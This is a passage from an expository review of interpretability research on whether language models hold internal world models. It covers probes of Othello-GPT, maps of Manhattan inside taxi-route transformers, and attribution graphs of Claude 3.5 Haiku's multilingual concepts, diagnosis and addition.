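One argument relies on how simple the successful probes are. A non-linear probe might compute the board from scattered clues, whereas a linear probe can do little more than read off what is already there. But a high score may still come from information that is easy to get. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested a program that was given who had played where and when but ignored all the flips, and it predicted about 80 per cent of the squares correctly. The linear probe for black and white scored only 74.5 per cent on the same games, so its result is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 98.6 per cent, which closes 92 per cent of the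 gap between the simple program and a perfect score.

The argument therefore holds, but only with the right labels. Finding them took a good guess about how the network represents the game, so a failed probe may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong labels.

Another argument uses the geometry of the probes. Li and colleagues treated each probe's list of weights as a point in space, plotted the 64 points, and joined those of neighbouring squares. The result looked somewhat like the grid of a board. However, the probes of the untrained network, whose weights were random, also gave a jumbled version of the grid. Some of the grid may come from the game and the probing method, because some traces of the moves survive in any network and neighbouring squares tend to have related histories in Othello.

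In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) later trained a probe that builds its answers from shared vectors, one for each square and one each for "mine", "yours" and "empty". It reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, where separate linear probes need 98,304. The vectors for the squares formed a curved surface ordered by rows and columns. Edits based on this probe also produced close to zero errors. The edits matter more than the shape, because the researchers trained the probe on real boards, where neighbouring squares are already related, and this could explain the shape.

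In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tried to avoid using probes. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion weights. When trained on the full set of random games, all of them chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but the error rate was 2.8 to 6.2 per cent when they had to produce two moves in a row. Models already trained on ordinary language usually did no better than those trained from scratch, and often did worse.

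Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a mapping that aligned one model's activations with another's. After the mapping, similarity scores ranged from about 69 to 97 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard regarded this as stronger evidence for an inner board than the earlier probes, and as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's view that a system trained only on form cannot connect it to anything else. But agreement between two models does not show that they share a board. The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games. Those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 27 to 38 per cent of the time, so they can't have shared a reliable board.

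The edits provide the strongest of the three arguments, because they test what the network does with its board. Their weakness is that, like some of the swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they had to be forceful. Li and colleagues found that after a single edit, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, since later layers also use information that the edit didn't touch, so they repeated the edit at each remaining layer. Still, it is hard to see how such crude edits could produce the right set of legal moves on so many different boards, including impossible ones, unless the network was using a board to choose them. In this respect, Othello-GPT resembles network A in the Dallas example, which works out its answer from the state.

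### Where the board stops mattering

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this order by comparing the earliest layer at which the probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the right moves appeared. From about the thirtieth move of the game, the right moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. This happened more often as the game went on, and the probes also became less accurate.

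One likely reason is that the end of the game allows shortcuts. When few squares are left, most of them are legal moves, and a rule such as "empty and surrounded by the player's own discs" may be good enough. Yet editing the network's internal board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors per position compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network therefore seems to use both its board and some shortcuts, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the answer "Austin" both by first identifying Texas and by a more direct route.

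Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability the network gives to illegal moves grew during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at the fifty-eighth move. Their probes could distinguish between kinds of illegal move, such as playing on an occupied square or failing to trap a disc, but they left it to future work to test whether the network uses these distinctions. They also cite an analysis by Jennifer Lin and colleagues, whose title calls what Othello-GPT learned a "bag of heuristics". On that view, the network updates its board with many small rules for particular patterns instead of one general rule for flipping discs.

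*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports that the network trained on random games did well on tests of whether a model tracks positions consistently, whereas the network trained on championship games did not. According to Cao and colleagues, the championship network could accept a next move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. Researchers found the same problem in a model trained on taxi routes. The quality of the inner board seems to depend heavily on the training games, and random play covers many more positions than expert play.

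Othello is also a very simple domain. It has 64 squares, each in one of three states, and the moves determine the board completely. Ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes, and its writers make mistakes and disagree. Researchers could check Othello-GPT's board because they already knew what it should be, but nobody has a complete list of the states that a chatbot should track when it reads a novel. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) extended probes and edits to chess, which is more complicated, but its moves also determine the board completely.

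### From a board to understanding

The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that Othello-GPT was "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models", and that he felt comfortable saying that LLMs understand the world to some extent. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also describes the network as having learned an internal model of the game's rules and board. Beckmann and Queloz say a model has "state-of-the-world understanding" when it connects features into facts and keeps track of changes, which is a fair description of following discs as they flip.

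Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, accept that models can have world models but deny that having one amounts to human-level understanding. They define a world model as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They give three examples of what a world model can leave out.

Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone sets up 641 dominoes as the input. One row falls if the machine finds a divisor, and another falls if it finds none. Someone who tracks every domino can explain why the "divisor" row never fell by pointing out that nothing knocked it over. But the primality of 641, which is not a fact about any domino, explains the behaviour of the whole machine.

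Their second example is mathematical proof. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Euclid proved that no finite list contains every prime. For the list 2, 3 and 5, he would multiply the three numbers and add 1 to get 31, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. The prime factors of 31 must therefore be missing from the list. Someone can check all of this without seeing that the purpose of adding 1 is to leave that remainder.

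Someone might picture electrons jumping between the fixed orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that Bohr proposed the orbits to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. In the philosopher Karl Popper's view, that person doesn't understand the theory as the solution to a problem.

Othello-GPT has a similar gap. The network trained on random games tracks the discs and identifies legal moves, but nothing in its training rewarded winning. A person like that would know the rules of Othello but not the point of playing. The championship network may have picked up some strategy. When Li and colleagues edited one square of its internal board at a time, its preferred move depended on many squares besides those that made the move legal, as we would expect if it had learned strategy from players who were trying to win. Its internal board was also less accurate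 than the other network's, so a network can be better at strategy and worse at tracking the board.

Gupta and Pruthi consider the reply that a world model could also include abstract states, such as "641 is prime". They answer that if a state can be anything, no failure could count against the theory, which has only moved the idea of understanding into its description of the states. This is a good objection to a general definition but a weaker one to claims about a particular model. Researchers can look for a feature that represents being prime, change it and see whether the model's explanations change, as they did with the discs. If they find nothing, the claim that this model represents primes in that way has failed a test.

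### Using a map and making one

Another objection applies even if Othello-GPT's internal board is perfect. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, describes two systems that have the same accurate map of six places. Both store it as a table of which places are directly connected and use the same procedure to find the shortest route. They therefore give the same answers to every question about the map, including new ones.

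Both systems then receive reports about a different set of passages between the six places, covering whether each of the 15 possible direct passages exists. One system fills in a new table, while the other keeps using its old one. Only the first can make a map from observations, but no question about the original map could have revealed this difference.

By this reasoning, the edits to Othello-GPT show that it uses a board to choose moves, but not that the finished network could work out the rules of another game from examples. Training produced the board from lists of moves alone, but that took millions of games, and the network is no longer in training. Wu therefore accepts Ng's claim if it means that the network has a working model of the board, but asks for further evidence if it means that the network can learn new worlds. A large language model may have this ability to some degree,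 since the GPT model that named colours after researchers had rotated the colour space had to learn the new pairing from examples in its prompt.

This objection limits what we can conclude from the board, but it doesn't refute the claim that the network understands Othello positions. A visitor who can find any route on a map of Lyon understands how the city is laid out, even if she could never have surveyed it. It is more worrying if a system can't use its own map for new tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Othello models on small sets of new outputs and checking whether they treated the same board in the same way. The models had made legal moves nearly all the time, but they did not rely on the board when they extended the new task to other cases. They therefore seem to understand less of the game than their legal moves suggested.

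## The taxi model: wrong turns with a correct map inside?

A model's legal moves can be weak evidence that it has a map of its situation. Keyon Vafa and colleagues show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the grid has 1,000 rows, more than 99 per cent of positions have no full column, so a program that picks columns at random and remembers nothing about the game can't make an illegal move in them.

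The main example used New York taxi records and a street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets, to generate routes. Each route became a line of text containing the starting junction, the destination and a list of directions such as N, NE and E. Three transformers were trained from scratch to predict the next direction, without the map as input. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with the street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and one from random walks. On new trips, all three gave valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible.

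### Two tests from the theory of automata

A *finite automaton* is a system with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state each input leads to. A taxi ride fits this description if the state is the taxi's current junction and destination, and the inputs are directions. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, for any two different states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. Routes that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations.

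Suppose a town has four junctions, A, B, C and D, joined by three two-way streets. One runs along the north side from A to B, one along the south side from C to D, and one along the east side from B to D.

| Junction | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| A (north-west) | East to B |
| B (north-east) | West to A, south to D |
| C (south-west) | East to D |
| D (south-east) | North to B, west to C |

The *compression* test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same junction. A taxi that starts at A and goes east then south ends at D, and so does one that starts at D and goes west then east. A model that never turns back unless it has to will continue west after the first ride and north after the second. Both moves are legal, but the model fails the test because they differ.

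The *distinction* test checks whether a model tells different places apart. East is the only legal move from both A and C, so a model that confuses them always gets the next move right. The confusion matters one step later, because "east, south" is legal only from A and "east, north" only from C.

Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations that the model accepted after one route, and counted the pair of routes as a failure if the model gave any step in those continuations a probability of 1 per cent or less after the other route. For distinction, they measured the share of the model's distinctions that were real (precision) and the share of real distinctions that the model made (recall). A perfect model scores 1 on every measure.

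| Training routes | Next move legal | Probe finds the junction | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures of 100 per cent are rounded. All three models score well on the older measures in the second and third columns, but the new tests separate the models and show flaws in each. However, the new tests put the shortest-route models at a disadvantage, because the test routes were random walks and a model trained only on efficient trips may treat a legal but pointless turn as impossible. Our model that avoids turning back fails for this reason, although it might represent the town perfectly.

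### Detours and impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues also forced detours on the models. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with another legal one, either a random move or the one the model ranked lowest. They closed no streets, and a valid route to the destination always remained. With detours at 1 per cent of steps, the shortest-route model's valid trips fell from 99 per cent to 69 per cent for random moves and 66 per cent for lowest-ranked ones. At 10 per cent of steps, they fell to 8 and 6 per cent. The random-route model was much more robust. It still completed 93 per cent of its trips when the lowest-ranked move was forced at half of all steps, and 51 per cent at three-quarters.

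To picture the map implied by a model's answers, Vafa and colleagues had the random-route model produce 6,400 rides between randomly chosen junctions. A program then drew a map from these rides, inventing a street only when a ride could not be explained by real ones. The map contained streets labelled north-west that headed east, and streets that would have to pass over others. The researchers also took rides that obeyed the real map and randomly corrupted them at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these was much closer to Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were not random. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the city's street map.

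They found a similar weakness in large language models with a puzzle about seating three people. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" and "Cat is in seat 3 and Ann is two seats away from her" describe the same arrangement, so any further statement consistent with one is consistent with the other. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression.

### A map in the activations

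The conclusion about the taxi model rests on its outputs. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activations of the large model trained on random routes, whose outputs implied the impossible streets. For each junction, they averaged the model's activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all junctions to get a direction representing that junction. At the eighteenth of the model's 48 layers, they could read the taxi's location from these directions at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of junctions.

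They then tested whether the model uses this information by "teleporting" the taxi. They chose a destination and two junctions next to it, from which a driver would have to make different moves. With the taxi at one junction, they subtracted that junction's direction from the activations and added the other's. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model then made the move that would have been right from the new location. It never made that move without the edit, and made it in 8 per cent of trials when the researchers used the directions of random junctions.

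A map has to include how locations connect, as well as the locations themselves. The researchers put a junction's direction into the model, fed it a move and looked at which junction's direction grew most. The correct next junction ranked first for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. Linear probes, tested on junctions left out of their training, predicted the next junction correctly 89.2 per cent of the time, against 0.03 per cent when the researchers shuffled the answers.

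The model also has what the researchers call a goal compass, a pattern in the activations that gives the direction of the destination. When they removed it, over 99 per cent of moves stayed legal, but on trips of 18 to 32 moves the share of rides that reached the destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent. The model's knowledge of the streets is therefore separate from its ability to tell which way to go.

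### How a good map gives wrong turns

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal moves to the step that locates the taxi on the map. The model stores 4,516 junctions in superposition, so their directions overlap. Suppose the true junction has the direction (1, 0) and a wrong one has (0.6, 0.8), and each junction's score is the dot product of its direction with the activation. If the model records the taxi's position with strength 5 and there is noise of (0, 2), the activation is (5, 2). The true junction scores 5 and the wrong one scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. If the strength drops to 3, the activation is (3, 2), so the true junction scores 3 and the wrong one scores 3.4. The model then chooses its next move as if the taxi were at the wrong junction.

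The taxi leaves the map mainly on rides unlike those in training. Destinations in the map-drawing test were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. The test rides also more often reached states in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. These states made up 5.4 per cent of the test rides and 0.1 per cent of training-like rides, but accounted for 57 per cent of the rides that left the map.

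Most slips do no harm, because junctions with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. In our four-junction town, A and C would lie close together, and a model that mistook A for C would still go east. It might then recover its true position before the next move, since the taxi model also uses its record of recent positions. When it does not recover, it may continue as if it were at the wrong junction. That could explain why the drawing program had to add such strange streets, and why random corruption did not produce them.

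The researchers also re-examined the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the model had located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors came in the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and only moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Compression therefore seems to measure how well the model handles long rides at least as much as whether it recognises that two routes end at the same place. The test can also give a poor model a misleadingly high score. Early in the training of a smaller network, the score was 0.40 even though fewer than 2 per cent of its rides stayed on the streets.

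### Containing a map and following it

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, partly because they are about different models. Beckmann and colleagues also ran their measurements on the shortest-route model and found little sign of a usable map.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions readable at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Junctions where teleporting usually worked | 14.9% | 94.0% |
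| Next junction predicted by probes | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Rides to distant destinations with no illegal move | 71.7% | 91.5% |
| Success with detours at three-quarters of steps | 0% | 63.1% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.52 |

The steep fall after a few detours came from the shortest-route model, and the internal and behavioural evidence for that model agree. A separately trained probe could still read the location from the model 92 per cent of the time, close to the 91 per cent Vafa's team reported. But teleporting succeeded in only 27 per cent of trials, compared with 82 to 87 per cent in models trained on random routes. The model therefore made little use of the location information, which the high probe score alone did not reveal.

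The disagreement over the random-route model is real, but it is mostly about whether "recovering a map" means containing a map or behaving in line with one. Vafa and colleagues define it by outputs, so that a model has recovered the map if it accepts all the legal routes and no others. By that definition, a model that has a perfect map but sometimes misapplies it hasn't recovered the map. Queloz and Beckmann call this kind of failure *misrecruitment* and deny that it shows a lack of understanding, though they distinguish how good a model's inner map is from how reliably the model uses it to answer.

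If the model fails only because it loses track of its location, telling it where it is should fix the errors. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by adding the model's internal direction for the true junction after every move. Rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, which removes about two-thirds of the failures. But success with detours rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The edit acted at a single layer and left the noise in place, so these results may understate what a full correction would do. For now, faulty location is a well-supported explanation for failures on ordinary long rides and a less complete one for failures on the other tests.

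The teleporting experiment changed the taxi's position but not the map. If researchers could also alter the activations to close a particular street, and the model then took another route, that would be stronger evidence that it navigates by its map of the streets.

Two models can have similar maps but follow them with different reliability. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that are narrower than the original large model and were trained on the taxi task for six passes through the data instead of one. By most of Beckmann and colleagues' measures, such a network's map is about as good as the large model's. Yet the network gets the taxi's location wrong at 0.56 per cent of steps, compared with 1.52 per cent for the large model, and succeeds on 77.5 per cent of detour rides.

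Vafa and colleagues used a strict definition because they hoped to get a map of a city by training a model on journeys through it. The discovery of an inner map does not yet fulfil that hope, because Beckmann and colleagues needed the real map to find it. They found the junctions by sorting the model's activations according to the taxi's true location.

### Orbits without gravity

A model may also predict well because its task does not require the deeper structure. Kepler described the planets' paths by their geometry, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, also led by Vafa, tests whether a transformer makes the same advance. The researchers trained it on planets' positions in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict orbits even in systems that were not in its training data. They then trained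 it further on a small set of examples giving the force on a planet at each point.

A model that already relied on Newton's law should need few examples to apply it to new cases, but this model predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

This shows that orbits can be predicted accurately without a grasp of gravity, as Kepler's own case might suggest. It is weaker evidence that the model contains nothing Newtonian, because the further training might have failed to draw on something Newtonian in the model, much as the taxi model can fail to apply its map. The researchers judged the model by how it extended the new task because they thought that inner mechanisms are hard to interpret and may not predict behaviour on new data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues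 (2026) note in *From Kepler to Newton* that earlier programs recovered physical laws, but typically with strong assumptions about physics built in.

The Othello models in the same study did not rely on the board in new tasks, and they tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. The taxi model also groups places by their legal moves, yet it can distinguish nearly all of them. Such grouping therefore does not by itself show that a map is missing.

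### Where the maps come from

Training on random walks also produced better maps in a simpler world. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models on walks around a grid of sixteen places. The places had new random names in every example, so the models had to work out from each walk which name belonged where. The model trained on random walks had a clear map by the middle layers. It still completed loops perfectly when the researchers erased its record of past directions from the eighth layer onwards, but erasing that record in the early layers ruined its answers on all but the shortest loops. Models trained to find shortest paths depended on the record in every layer. Further training on random walks improved one of these models' results but did not change its method.

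A likely reason is that a wanderer may take any legal turn, so predicting its options requires knowing where it is, while someone who always takes the shortest route is easier to predict from the route so far. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies this link in a world simple enough to calculate exactly. A walker must be back at its starting point after 20 steps. If it is two squares east with two steps left, it has to go west twice, however it got there, so only its position and the time remaining matter. Transformers trained on such walks represented both right after their first attention step. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time, predicted just as well without a separate stage that represents position. Networks that behave the same may therefore differ in how easy it is to find a map inside them.

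Some maps need no tracking. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that simple statistics of which words occur together explain why language models represent geography as a curved sheet and the months as a circle. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applies probes to older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words around it, and recovers the approximate coordinates of places. Vectors for southern places, for example, lie closer to those for "mozambican" and "dengue". A probe that finds a map of the world in a language model may therefore be detecting which words occur together.

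This objection does not apply to the main finding about the taxi model. No word in the input names the junction that a taxi has reached after thirty turns, so the model has to work it out from the route. The objection applies more strongly to another result, that Beckmann and colleagues could read each junction's latitude and longitude from its direction in the activations. Their readout accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation in the trained model, but also about half in an untrained one, and they did not show that the model uses these coordinates to navigate.

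## Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku: shared concepts, a diagnosis and a sum

Researchers could use the street map of Manhattan to decide what to look for inside the taxi model. They have no such guide for a chatbot, so they need a way to find features they did not think of in advance. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a *sparse autoencoder* to do this for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

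A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of directions from a long list. Its training rewards accuracy and penalises using many directions at once, which favours directions that each represent something specific. The longest list had about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were active at a time on average. The active directions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

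### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. Calling one "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" suggests that it responds whenever the bridge comes up (*sensitivity*), that it responds only then (*specificity*), and that the model uses it when producing text about the bridge (*causal effect*). Each claim needs its own evidence.

Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure because doing so requires an unbiased sample of texts about the subject. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. It also responded to photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

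To test specificity, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, read about 1,000 passages that activated the feature and score how well each fitted the name. Passages that activated it strongly fitted well, but weaker activations also came from similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name gives a false sense of security, because most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

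Both can be right. Suppose a collection of texts contains 1,000 tokens about the bridge, and that the feature behaves as follows:

| What counts as a response | Responses to bridge tokens | Responses to other tokens | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any activation | 900 | 2,100 | 90% | 30% |
| Strong activation only | 600 | 10 | 60% | 98% |

Specificity here is the share of the feature's activations that concern the bridge. If only strong activations count, the feature looks almost perfectly specific but misses 40 per cent of the bridge tokens.

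To test for a causal effect, the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value. The model then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature affects the model's output rather than merely accompanying mentions of the bridge. But the feature never gets that high in ordinary use, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what it normally does.

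A feature for errors in computer code gives somewhat better evidence, because the researchers tested both raising and lowering it. It responded to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When they raised it on a correct program, the model invented an error message. When they lowered it on a faulty one, the model gave the result the program would have produced without the fault.

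*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prefers the neutral word "feature" for what the autoencoder finds, but allows that many features may correspond to concepts. It also notes that just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and that Claude itself interpreted them. Even a perfect concept of the bridge would be only a small part of understanding, which also requires connecting one thing with another.

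### How to draw an attribution graph

Anthropic's researchers studied such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku using *attribution graphs*, diagrams of how features influence one another as the model produces a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

The researchers first build a replacement for the model's MLPs, the components whose neurons are hard to interpret. The replacement is made of features, 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with few features active at a time. It only approximates the MLPs. When a smaller, 18-layer model ran with such a replacement, it predicted the same next token as the original model on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was very confident.

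For the prompt under study, the researchers therefore add *error terms*, which make up the difference between the replacement and the original at each point. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine the positions each attention head draws information from. The corrected replacement then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error terms.

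Next they calculate the connections, or *edges*. An edge's strength is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight that links it to the later one. Suppose a Texas feature receives input from a Dallas feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, a "state" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.25, and an error term that contributes −0.3. The total is 2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 2.2. If the Texas feature's threshold is 1, it becomes active. Without the Dallas input, the total would be 0.2 and the feature would stay inactive.

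A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the parts that contribute least to the output. This *pruning* typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then sort the hundreds of remaining nodes by hand, grouping those with similar meanings. They also alter the same features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. Without this step, the graph might describe a mechanism that only the replacement model has.

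Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Their findings therefore show that certain mechanisms exist in the model, but not how common they are. The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend where they do, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out to explain a few months later in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

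### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for "small" and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and selected the word. Of the 27 features that the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts.

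They then replaced one part of the computation at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

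These swaps come close to meeting Martin Davies's condition for tacit knowledge, which requires that a single mechanism produce a whole group of answers. If the model had a separate list of opposites for each language, we would not expect its French and Chinese answers to change when researchers inserted features from an English prompt.

To find out how far the sharing extends, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics with their translations and recorded which features each version activated. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If the English version activates six features and the French version five, with four in common, seven are active in at least one and the overlap is 4/7, or 0.57. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

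Overlap was highest in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more overlap than a smaller Anthropic model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. The evidence that sharing grows with size comes from comparing only these two models, which may have differed in other ways too.

The sharing between languages is incomplete. Only 10 of the 27 multilingual features appeared in the pruned graphs for all three prompts, and the features for largeness favoured English words. The synonym swap began to work only at about four times the features' normal strength, and the researchers used six times. An important link, from opposites to largeness, ran through attention and was missing from the graph as a result, so the evidence for it comes from the swaps.

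Bender and Koller would raise a different objection, that features shared by "small", "petit" and the Chinese word connect expressions with one another, which on their view is still form without meaning. The finding does count against the idea that the model merely continues strings of words, since the three prompts have hardly any words in common. But it does not show what makes the shared feature about size. To explain that, a defender needs a theory of reference, such as one based on training history.

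### From symptoms to the next question

In another prompt, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked which one other symptom to check for and suggested visual disturbances. Its next most likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt does not mention.

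In the attribution graph, the patient's condition activated a group of features for preeclampsia, some of which respond most strongly to the word itself. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms, including the two the model was most likely to name. Features for a rival diagnosis, a gallbladder or bile duct disorder, were also active.

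When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its other symptoms switched off. The model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which is common in gallbladder disorders. The new answer matters more than the loss of the old one, because damage to almost any part of a model could spoil an answer, but here the model gave a sensible question for the other diagnosis it had been representing.

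This fits the idea of grasping connections quite well, since an unstated diagnosis links the symptoms to the question. But a small medical index could do something similar with two tables, one from symptoms to diseases and one from diseases to their other symptoms. The index would have no information about why preeclampsia affects eyesight, and the graph shows no sign that the model used any either, though the question did not require it. The doctor in Queloz and Beckmann's example would need to know whether the model had grasped how causes, symptoms and treatments fit together. A stronger test would ask the model what should happen to the patient if one of the causes changed, and trace how it reached its answer.

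Lindsey and colleagues call this a brief case study with textbook symptoms, and their other medical examples are less clear-cut. For a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. His symptoms clearly contributed to the activity of features for heart failure, but only weakly to that of features for a sudden blockage of the heart's blood supply, which were also active. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain would be under each diagnosis.

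### Adding 36 and 59

For 36 + 59, the estimating path starts from features for numbers of roughly the right size and ends with a feature for sums near 92. The last-digit path contains a feature that activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which leads to features for sums that end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next closest is 85, so the estimate can be off by several units without changing the answer. This method has no step that corresponds to carrying the 1.

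The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. That alone does not count against understanding, because the school method uses such a table too. The feature was also active in text that contains no written sum, a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model uses these features to compute the last digit.

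The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given a line of code that multiplies 4 + 5 by 3, it answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed towards the answer 9, but features that responded to the longer expression passed the 9 on to the multiplication. A stored answer to "4 + 5" could not produce 27 without further mechanisms.

### Rules of thumb or an algorithm?

Other researchers have traced addition in models with public weights, and they disagree about what to call it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) studied four models, including two versions of Llama 3, and described their arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama 3 raised the score of every answer between 150 and 180. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of answers from 140 to 165, and a third raises the scores of answers ending in 8. Only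 158 gets a higher score from all three, so together they can pick out the correct answer without any one of them calculating it.

They classified 91 per cent of the most important neurons as heuristics of this general kind. Removing neurons whose rules applied to a sum lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of other neurons. In a model called Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The heuristics built up gradually during training, without the switch from memorised answers to a rule that Nanda and colleagues saw in their small network.

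Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to that rule in three models, two of which Nikankin's team had also studied. They propose that a model stores each number as a position on a line, which represents its size, and a position on each of four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units respectively. The 10-unit dial gives the last digit, and the 2-unit dial shows whether the number is odd or even. The model then adds by turning the dials.

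To test this, they ran the model on one sum and inserted the activation for a number from another sum. The real activation raised the score of the other sum's answer by up to 8.3. A reconstruction from the line and dials, which uses only nine quantities, raised it by up to 7.2. The reconstruction did less well for division and for multiplying by 1.5, so the model probably stores more about numbers than the line and dials capture.

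Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, help explain how both descriptions could fit. In one layer of Llama 3.1, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, that the model relies on heavily for addition. Switching these neurons off cut accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off every other neuron in the layer instead left accuracy at 86 per cent.

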